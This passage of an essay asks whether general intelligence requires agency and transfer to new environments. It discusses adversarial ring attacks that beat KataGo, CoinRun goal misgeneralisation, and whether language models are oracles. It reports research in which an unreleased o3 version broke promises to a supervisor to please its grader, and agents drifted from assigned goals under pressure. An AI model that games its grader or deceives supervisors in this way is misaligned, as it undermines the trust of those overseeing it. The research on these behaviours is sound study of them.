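Beating KataGo at ordinary Go is much harder. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1, according to the Korean journalist 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In the second game Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin still said he had thought at one point that he would lose. By contrast, an amateur who knew the right trick could beat a different version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

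### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that handles information from distant parts of the board differently.

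The table shows how often new or retrained attackers won. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move. For the December 2023 version of KataGo, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
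| Practice with rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and then a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

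Each repair made attacks take more computation, and the retrained programs nearly always beat the attackers they had practised against. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. None of the three repairs stopped every new attack, though, and most of the successful attacks still used some kind of ring.

The rings look much alike to a human. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach a novice to defend against them, and that the differences between versions hardly affect how difficult the defence is. KataGo learned to handle one version and then lost to another. The rules, the board and the legal moves were the same, but the slightly different ring was unfamiliar enough to make KataGo lose.

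KataGo is competent only at Go, and even there its competence has gaps. The gaps may come from the training procedure as well as from the individual program, since several independently trained programs share the weakness and changing the type of network didn't remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never explore some kinds of position.

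### Success in a stable setting

The AI researcher Pei Wang (not the Wang of the Go experiments) offers one reason to include unfamiliar problems in a definition of general intelligence, even if an agent does well at the ones it actually has. His definition, as Crosby and Shevlin (2020) describe it in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes intelligence the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system copes without knowing everything it needs to know or having time to work it all out.

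Crosby and Shevlin agree that this captures something important. An organism with simple goals in a stable environment can thrive using very simple strategies. They call such organisms "Resilient Idiots" and give nematode worms and shellfish as examples. A shellfish that has everything it needs on its rock is successful, but that is poor evidence of intelligence.

A trained chess program is a mixed case under Wang's definition. Its resources are insufficient because it can't examine every possible continuation, yet it plays very well. But its network doesn't change after training, so it doesn't adapt as it plays more games.

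Crosby and Shevlin think Wang's definition excludes too much, and would give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them. One of their counterexamples is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees can navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and keeping track of their own speed and direction. A bee can therefore almost always find its way home, but it seems wrong to deny it intelligence for that reason.

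Their other reason is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get dressed. They add that most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could feed and shelter ourselves without our society's knowledge and technology. KataGo also fits the description fairly well.

This amendment would let some specialists back in, so it is awkward support for the transfer clause. But Crosby and Shevlin are defining intelligence, while the agency definition is about general intelligence. Under the agency definition, one can still say that the bee navigates intelligently and that KataGo plays Go intelligently, but neither ability shows much generality. The worm and the shellfish don't meet either definition.

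### A new environment or a new instance?

All of these verdicts depend on telling a new environment from a new instance of an old one. Most serious chess games soon reach a position the players have never seen, but nobody thinks a chess program therefore copes with unfamiliar environments. Switching from chess to Go is clearly a bigger change. It is harder to classify a cricket four centimetres from where the wasp left it, or a ring of stones with an unusual shape.

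Under Legg and Hutter's formula, two coins bent by slightly different amounts are different environments, and so are two chess opponents with different styles. A chess program would therefore be in a new environment whenever it played a new opponent, which makes the transfer clause far too easy to satisfy.

We could instead say that an environment is new only when the rules change. This works for board games, but it counts every ring of stones as part of the old environment, so KataGo's defeats wouldn't be failures of transfer. It is also hard to apply to a town, which has no rulebook.

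We could also call a situation new if the agent's existing methods fail there. That fits KataGo, but then no agent could satisfy the clause, because we would have to call any situation where it succeeded familiar.

Yudkowsky and Soares say on If Anyone Builds It that they have no way to quantify environments. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 takes a practical approach by testing agents in environments they have never seen.

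The experiments with dogs suggest another practical approach: a tester can identify a shortcut in advance, such as pulling the string that ends nearest the food, and then set a problem where that shortcut fails. The test isn't circular, because the problem is new relative to the shortcut whether or not the agent solves it.

But the tester has to think of the right shortcut. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring before a program found it.

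## CoinRun: an agent that keeps its skill and pursues a different goal

KataGo lost to the rings because its skill failed in an unfamiliar position. An agent can also keep its skill in an unfamiliar environment but use it to pursue a goal its makers never intended. The best-known case is a program that plays CoinRun, a simple video game.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The network practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. In every level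 the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

The agent's score can hide this, because any agent that runs through the levels will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

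The agent's behaviour could also be explained by a goal other than "go right", such as reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right. But the part of the program that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them.

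Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward was correct, since only coins earned a reward, but the training levels did not reward seeking the coin any more than heading for the right-hand end.

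Sometimes it's unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might have chosen the gem too.

More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with a method that automatically favours training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible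 score. These are often levels where the intended goal and its substitute are in different places.

Without such variety, what an agent learns to pursue depends on its whole training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects. The agents pursued fairly consistent goals even when neither object was one they had been trained to find. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often survived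 the second.

### Agents that can read their instructions

An agent that uses a language model to choose its actions can be given its goal in words. This should make goal misgeneralisation less likely, and it seems to in simple cases.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told a language model to walk across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. But it reached the goal square 98.9% of the time, so the key was more of a distraction than a rival goal.

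Agents have more trouble keeping an assigned goal over longer tasks. *Technical Report* (2025) studied this "goal drift" in language-model agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. All of them drifted to some extent under pressure to pursue the other goal, but less so when their instructions explicitly told them to ignore competing aims. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models strongly resisted the same pressure, but many still drifted when their context included a simulation in which the goal had switched.

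The closest parallel to the moved coin involves the automatic grader that scores a model's answers in training. A model that tries to do what its developers intended and one that tries to score well with the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents to tell the two apart (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

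The researchers tried this on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader, much as training on CoinRun produced an agent that moves to the right.

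### Does the CoinRun agent fail the definition?

The CoinRun agent remained competent in the new levels, though a change within one video game is only limited evidence of transfer. The agency definition also requires the agent to keep pursuing its goals, and whether it did depends on which goals count as its own.

The definition's wording allows the goal to be either the one the researchers assigned or the one the agent's behaviour was directed towards. On the first reading the agent fails, because it collected coins reliably in training and then ran past them. On the second it passes this part of the test, because on that view it had been heading right all along and kept doing so in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

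Legg and Hutter's formula settles the matter because it counts only reward, and the agent gets none for a coin it misses. But ordinary usage seems to favour judging the agent by its own goals. If someone sends the woman from the train to find the post office and she goes to the museum instead, she may be unreliable, but nobody would conclude that she can't find her way around a strange town.

Judging an agent by its own goals is risky because an observer could choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. A CoinRun character stuck in a corner would then count as succeeding at staying there, and no agent could ever fail. Anyone who reads the definition this way therefore needs a disciplined method for working out which goals an agent has.

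### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to use physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second is to rely on the thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs.

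Under the stance, the CoinRun agent clearly wants to go right, not to get the coin. An observer who assumes this will predict its behaviour well in both training and the tests, including that it runs through the permeable wall. An observer who assumes that it wants the coin will predict its behaviour well in training but badly in the tests.

The stance works on thermostats too. Dennett says a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Many people find this absurd, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (not the Bennett who criticised Legg and Hutter's formula) gives a reason in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He would allow talk of goals only where it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal looking for food makes many different movements in response to many different sights and smells, and all they have in common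 is that they tend to lead to food. A thermostat doesn't need this kind of explanation, because "when the temperature falls below 65 degrees, it closes the switch" covers everything it does.

The dogs that licked, pawed and pulled to get a treat out of a box easily meet Bennett's condition. It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent does. It has to deal with a variety of obstacles, but it may mostly follow the rule "press right, and jump if something is in the way", which would make it more like the thermostat than the dogs.

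Langosco and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation numerically, using a 20-by-20 grid in place of CoinRun. Starting from equal odds, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than a device following a fixed rule about what is in front of it. The probability was at least 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former position, the same as for a path to its real position, so heading for the wrong place is still good evidence of having a goal. The probability was only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened to meet a memorised route.

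### A test that changes what actions do

If we judge a system by what it actually does, we may credit it with something it achieved by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

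Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Trying to go left now gives it the better chance. A mouse that learns this and switches is an agent under the test, and its switch shows that it was after the cheese rather than the right-hand square.

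Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers, taken together, are an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the program no longer changes, so it can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. If someone swapped the left and right buttons in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' network couldn't detect the change, because it receives one image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. It would presumably run into the left-hand edge of the level.

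The training process would adapt, since retraining with the new buttons should produce a network that uses them correctly. Training also responds to the position of the coin, as the experiments with more varied levels showed. So under this test, the agent is the network together with its training, and its goal is the coin. The finished program, which showed the goal of going right when it was tested, doesn't count as an agent. If we judge a system as it arrives in the new environment, which seemed best for AlphaZero, we must either give up this test or deny that the CoinRun program is an agent.

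### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure. Its first example is also a mouse. Cheese lies to the mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which side it is on before moving left or right. An observer who assumes nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half. The measure is how much better the observer could predict the mouse's move by assuming that it wants the cheese and has the level of competence that best fits its behaviour.

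If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, this works out as

score = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.69 − 0.18 − 0.32 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because it is just as predictable.

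The same formula works for a thermostat that switches the heating on or off in a room equally likely to be too cold or too warm. It also works for a toy version of CoinRun in which the agent chooses once between left and right and always goes right.

| System | Proposed goal | How often it moves towards the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Thermostat | Set temperature | 100% | 0.69 |
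| CoinRun agent, coin always on the right | Coin | 100% | 0.69 |
| The same | Right-hand end | 100% | 0.69 |
| CoinRun agent, coin on either side | Coin | 50% | 0 |
| The same | Right-hand end | 100% | 0.69 |

The thermostat scores higher than the mouse. Its score can rise further because the measure adds up over decisions, and ten perfect choices would score 6.9. The high score makes sense because MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence that a system is directed towards a goal, and there is plenty of evidence about what a thermostat is directed towards. The score doesn't measure intelligence, so the definition still needs the requirement of transfer to exclude the thermostat.

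In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end have the same score, so watching the agent there can't show which goal it is pursuing. The scores differ only when the coin is moved. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be those that still predict its behaviour when the environment changes.

This is a problem for the agency definition, which assumes the goal is already known and uses unfamiliar environments to test how competently the agent pursues it. If we also need unfamiliar environments to identify the goal, we can't safely use the same result for both purposes. A tester could avoid this problem by using some new levels to identify the goal and others to measure competence.

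The measure also depends on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. "Press the right-hand button" is an empty goal of this kind. "Be further to the right" is a better goal to test, because an agent could press the button and still fail to move right if it ran into an obstacle.

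Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that problems like these can't be solved, because one can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One could also ask whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a particular model fits a system.

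They are probably right that behaviour never fully determines a goal, but it can still rule some goals out. The permeable wall test gave good reason to reject "go to the wall", even if nobody can say whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the end of the level. Such tests are a limited guide to the next environment, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can predict there from behaviour alone.

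An agent's lack of ability can also look like a lack of interest. To separate the two, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a model on the separate parts of a task, estimates how well it could do on the whole, and then measures how much of that ability it uses. A similar analysis might have helped explain the behaviour of the dogs that stood at the fence, unable to leave the food in front of them. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model and decoded a rough map of the grid, with the positions of the model and the goal. A behavioural definition of intelligence can't include such evidence, but a tester could still use it to choose between two goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

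### Whose goal is it?

All these methods start from a goal that an observer proposes. Some critics object that a goal has to come from the agent, and that definitions like Legg and Hutter's are wrong to let a tester supply it.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, bases this objection on biology. An organism depends on its environment to stay alive, so what happens there matters to it, and it acts on its own behalf. Nothing matters to a machine in this way. A test is like a game in which the tester decides what counts as winning, but an agent may be using the game to pursue its own goals. A tool has no goals of its own, so Bruiger thinks it shows only the "derived intelligence" of the people who design or use it.

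The CoinRun agent fits badly into this division. Going right doesn't help it survive, nor is it the goal its designers intended, which was to get the coin. The idea of derived intelligence is also hard to apply to AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than the people who built it.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the usual definition gives the agent a goal, and therefore a problem that somebody has already defined. They argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when the agent forms or identifies the problems to be solved. A universal goal that covered all the others would not help, in their view, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of them would damage its chances of achieving the rest. They would rather study how an agent comes to have a point of view and goals.

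The usual reply is that assigned goals are enough for measurement, even if the agent doesn't care about them for their own sake. The woman uses much the same abilities to find a café for herself as she would to find one for a stranger who asked. A tester comparing two agents also has to give them the same task, which is impossible if each pursues only what it likes.

It does require the agent to adopt the goal, however, and CoinRun shows that an agent can fail to do this without anyone noticing. The agent performed excellently in training, and its trainers could have kept believing that it wanted coins as long as they didn't move them. An assigned goal is a fair basis for measurement only after the tester has checked that the agent is pursuing that goal and not something that usually goes with it, by testing the agent in situations where the two call for different behavior.

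The reply is weaker against Weinbaum and Veitas. Tests can require an agent to find intermediate goals, as when the language model had to fetch a key before it could open the door, but somebody still chose the final goal. If the woman decides to stay in the town and open a bakery, she has noticed an opportunity and made it her goal. A test with an assigned goal would not measure that ability. The agency definition could include it, but scoring it would be difficult because the tester would have to judge whether the agent had chosen a good problem as well as whether it had solved it.

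## Language models that answer questions without goals of their own

Suppose the woman at the station uses her phone to ask a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, where she can eat. It may give her better directions than a passer-by would, but it has no need for food itself and does nothing more until she types again. If general intelligence requires pursuing goals, a system like this may have no general intelligence, however good its answers are.

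### The case for the oracle

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, under which a system qualifies if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. The system needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Erika Johnson's description of the article for the University of California, they don't think it needs to be perfect, master every field, think like a human, or have abilities beyond those of any human.

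Chen and colleagues look for evidence of general intelligence at three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test run by other researchers at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle level is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

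They admit that the models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. Even coding agents, which can add features and fix bugs by themselves, typically wait for a user to start them. But in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

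Other examples in the article are an alien that people would call intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking, who was no less intelligent for being unable to move. These examples support the claim that intelligence doesn't require motor skills. They don't show that intelligence is possible without goals, because Hawking had goals and the alien presumably does too, so only the oracle tests the agency clause.

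### Must a general intelligence choose its own goals?

Will Conner, in a comment on Daily Nous, finds the reply about the oracle much too short. Conner, who doesn't claim to be an expert, thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer its knowledge across domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue those goals adaptively. This is close to the agency definition, but it also requires the agent to form its own goals. If this view is right, a system that only answers questions can't have general intelligence.

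Some specialists agree. Roli and others wrote in 2022 that a truly general AI would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously", one of the definitions that Calderonio (2025) collects in *The Start Button Problem*.

Conner also suspects that Chen and colleagues have confused intelligence with general intelligence. We might call a brain in a vat intelligent without thinking it could solve many kinds of problems. This objection is reasonable for the brain in a vat, but weaker for the oracle, which is assumed to be able to answer questions about anything.

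An unnamed commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that general intelligence requires goals because nobody has specified the task in a truly novel situation, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. On this view, a system that can't do this has only "a mere menu" of abilities, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever chooses from it. The commenter also says the real oracle is a bad comparison because people thought a god's purposes lay behind it. This objection hardly matters because Chen and colleagues say what they mean by an oracle.

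The argument about novelty is better, but it depends on which goals have to be new. If intermediate goals count, language models already form them. A reply on Leiter Reports points out that models trained to reason at length set themselves subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end. If only final goals count, the requirement may exclude dogs. The woman's dog found a new way to get food after its train ride, but it had wanted food before the ride too, so it didn't need a new goal.

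The intelligence probably doesn't always belong to the user, either. Suppose the woman is too tired to think, so at every corner she tells the oracle what she can see and does whatever it says until she reaches the bakery. She would still be looking for it if the oracle had been worse, and almost anyone who could walk and describe a street would have done as well with the same oracle. Most of the intelligence was therefore the oracle's, although the woman supplied the goal and did the walking.

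### What benchmark scores leave open

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mainly criticize the evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. They think that people who announce its arrival rely too much on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems. A benchmark usually isolates one ability under controlled conditions. Developers can train on similar problems, and a system that scores well may do badly when real conditions differ only slightly. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed even the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges.

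This is a good objection to inferring general intelligence from high scores alone, and it bears directly on transfer. Chen and colleagues offer more than one kind of evidence, but olympiad medals and exam results don't show how a model would perform in an unfamiliar environment.

The disagreement about transfer extends to the speed of learning. One objection is that language models need vastly more text than a child hears. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but a newcomer to a town has to learn her way around soon enough to find food, so the speed of learning matters more if the test is an unfamiliar environment.

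Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. The finding is useful, but it is a weak argument against behavioural definitions, because overconfidence is itself behaviour and a test that measured confidence as well as ratings would detect it.

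Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that current models "lack persistent goals". Chen and colleagues had already granted that the models have no independent goals, so the dispute about agency is over whether this matters. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say it does because "autonomous goal-directed behavior" was among the original standards for AGI, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of those standards. But Legg and Hutter's agents pursue whatever a tester rewards, and their definition doesn't require an agent to choose its goal or to keep it after the test.

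Two other replies concern how a system works rather than its goals. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, without supposing that they are intelligent. Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table could give the same answers. A behavioural definition deliberately ignores such facts about mechanism.

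Part of the dispute is about words. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse critics who require motor control, a human ability, of human-centred bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the title of Chen and colleagues' article may be yes in one sense and no in another.

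### Intelligence that nobody can see

Legg and Hutter require goals for a different reason, which is that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

Legg and Hutter's argument is about evidence. A system without goals may still have intelligence that nobody can observe or use, as they in effect concede. The argument gives testers a good reason to study systems with goals, but it doesn't establish that having goals is part of being intelligent.

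The oracle is a problem even for the modest conclusion. It has no goals of its own, yet anyone can observe its intelligence by asking it a question. Its answers also have practical consequences, since the woman can get breakfast by following its directions to the bakery. The oracle shows no intelligence between questions, but that doesn't rule it out as intelligent, because the woman shows none while she is asleep.

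Legg and Hutter could answer that the tester supplies a goal by asking the question, and that the oracle doesn't need to have that goal itself. They wanted their measure to cover chatbots and prediction programs as well as dogs and flies, and they thought that seemingly any game, problem or test would fit their framework. For the oracle, the question is the observation, the answer is the action, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Two Coins Game already works like this, since the player answers the same question every round.

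So the oracle either has a goal as soon as someone asks it a question, or shows that we can observe intelligence without a goal. Legg and Hutter's argument doesn't exclude the oracle in either case.

Legg and Hutter have a separate reason to want an agent to do more than answer questions. The C-Test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, includes problems such as continuing the series a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter admire the test but object that its environments are passive, because the agent only has to work out a pattern and never has to intervene. They say success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They raise a similar doubt about defining intelligence as knowledge, since a library might then count as intelligent. They would require an agent to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose.

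### Is "answer correctly" a goal?

If goals that a tester assigns count, then answering correctly is a goal. It also fits how developers now train language models. Early models learned mainly to predict the next word, and critics often say that this is still all they do. But a commenter on Leiter Reports explains that newer models also practise on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and that training rewards them for getting those right. (As CoinRun showed, success in training may fit more than one goal.)

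But a pocket calculator then has a goal too, which is to get sums right. Chen and colleagues use the calculator as their standard example of something without general intelligence, and most people would agree. The agency definition can still exclude it, but only through the transfer clause, as with the thermostat, because a calculator can't do anything except arithmetic.

Having no effect on what it observes next seems a poor reason to exclude the oracle. An agent's actions must have such an effect, and the oracle's answers have none if it is given a list of unrelated questions and never told whether it was right. But they would have one as soon as somebody asked a follow-up question, and it would be odd if that made the oracle generally intelligent.

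The verdict therefore depends on how much agency the clause demands:

| System | Works towards an outcome that someone sets | Acts, sees the result and adjusts | Chooses its own final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | No | No |
| Oracle with a list of unrelated questions | Yes | No | No |
| Language model in a conversation | Yes | A little | No |
| Language model as a coding agent | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
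| Dog | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The goal requirement excludes very little if working towards a set outcome is enough. If it requires choosing final goals, it excludes every machine in the table and perhaps the dog. The most natural version requires an agent to act and adjust, but this excludes an oracle that could guide a stranger through any town. That exclusion seems wrong for a definition of general intelligence, although it might be right for a definition of agency.

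Acting and adjusting are still worth testing. A system can answer a question correctly because it has seen it before, but a long task in a new environment usually involves problems that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Definitions that leave agency out

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

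| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

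Nothing on the list requires a system to have goals of its own. Planning and adaptation are worth 1% each, so a system that could do neither could still reach 98%. The sample problem for planning is a question whose answer is a 14-day itinerary for London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that uses only direct flights and allows for meeting a friend. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the subject has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Adaptation is one of the items closest to the agency definition, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

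The zeros for storing long-term memories would also matter more under the agency definition than their one-tenth weight in the total score, because an agent that forgot what it had learned about an unfamiliar environment would have to learn it again each time.

The two definitions give nearly opposite results for some systems. A dog can't read, write or do algebra, so it would score very low on a test for educated adults, while GPT-5 scores more than 50%. Under the agency definition, the dog has some general intelligence, and it is uncertain whether a system that only answers questions has any.

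Hendrycks and colleagues also show that one can reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion without the agency clause. By their standard, GPT-5 fell well short of AGI because of gaps in memory and perception. Marcus co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Chen and colleagues. Both papers require breadth, but the ten abilities in the Hendrycks paper don't include the autonomous goal-directed behaviour that the reply calls an original standard.

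"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, separates the issues more explicitly. According to Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it distinguishes depth, or performance on specific tasks, from breadth, or generality across tasks. It treats autonomy separately, as how much people leave to the system, so a highly capable system could still be a tool that people consult. The oracle would then have high capability and generality but low autonomy, which seems a better description than saying it has no general intelligence.

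Krakauer prefers the psychologists' meaning of general intelligence, a correlation between abilities. Among 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Some of this reflects progress over time, because later models were better than early ones across the board. In a separate analysis of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for later ones, though there were only four later models. This measure doesn't involve goals, and like the general factor in dogs, it describes differences within a group rather than the breadth of any one member's abilities.

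### The same model as an agent

A developer can turn a language model that answers questions into one that acts by putting it in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of commands it can use, such as opening a file or running code. The model replies with a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model has finished. Developers usually give models extra training for this kind of work, but the same model can then both chat and act.

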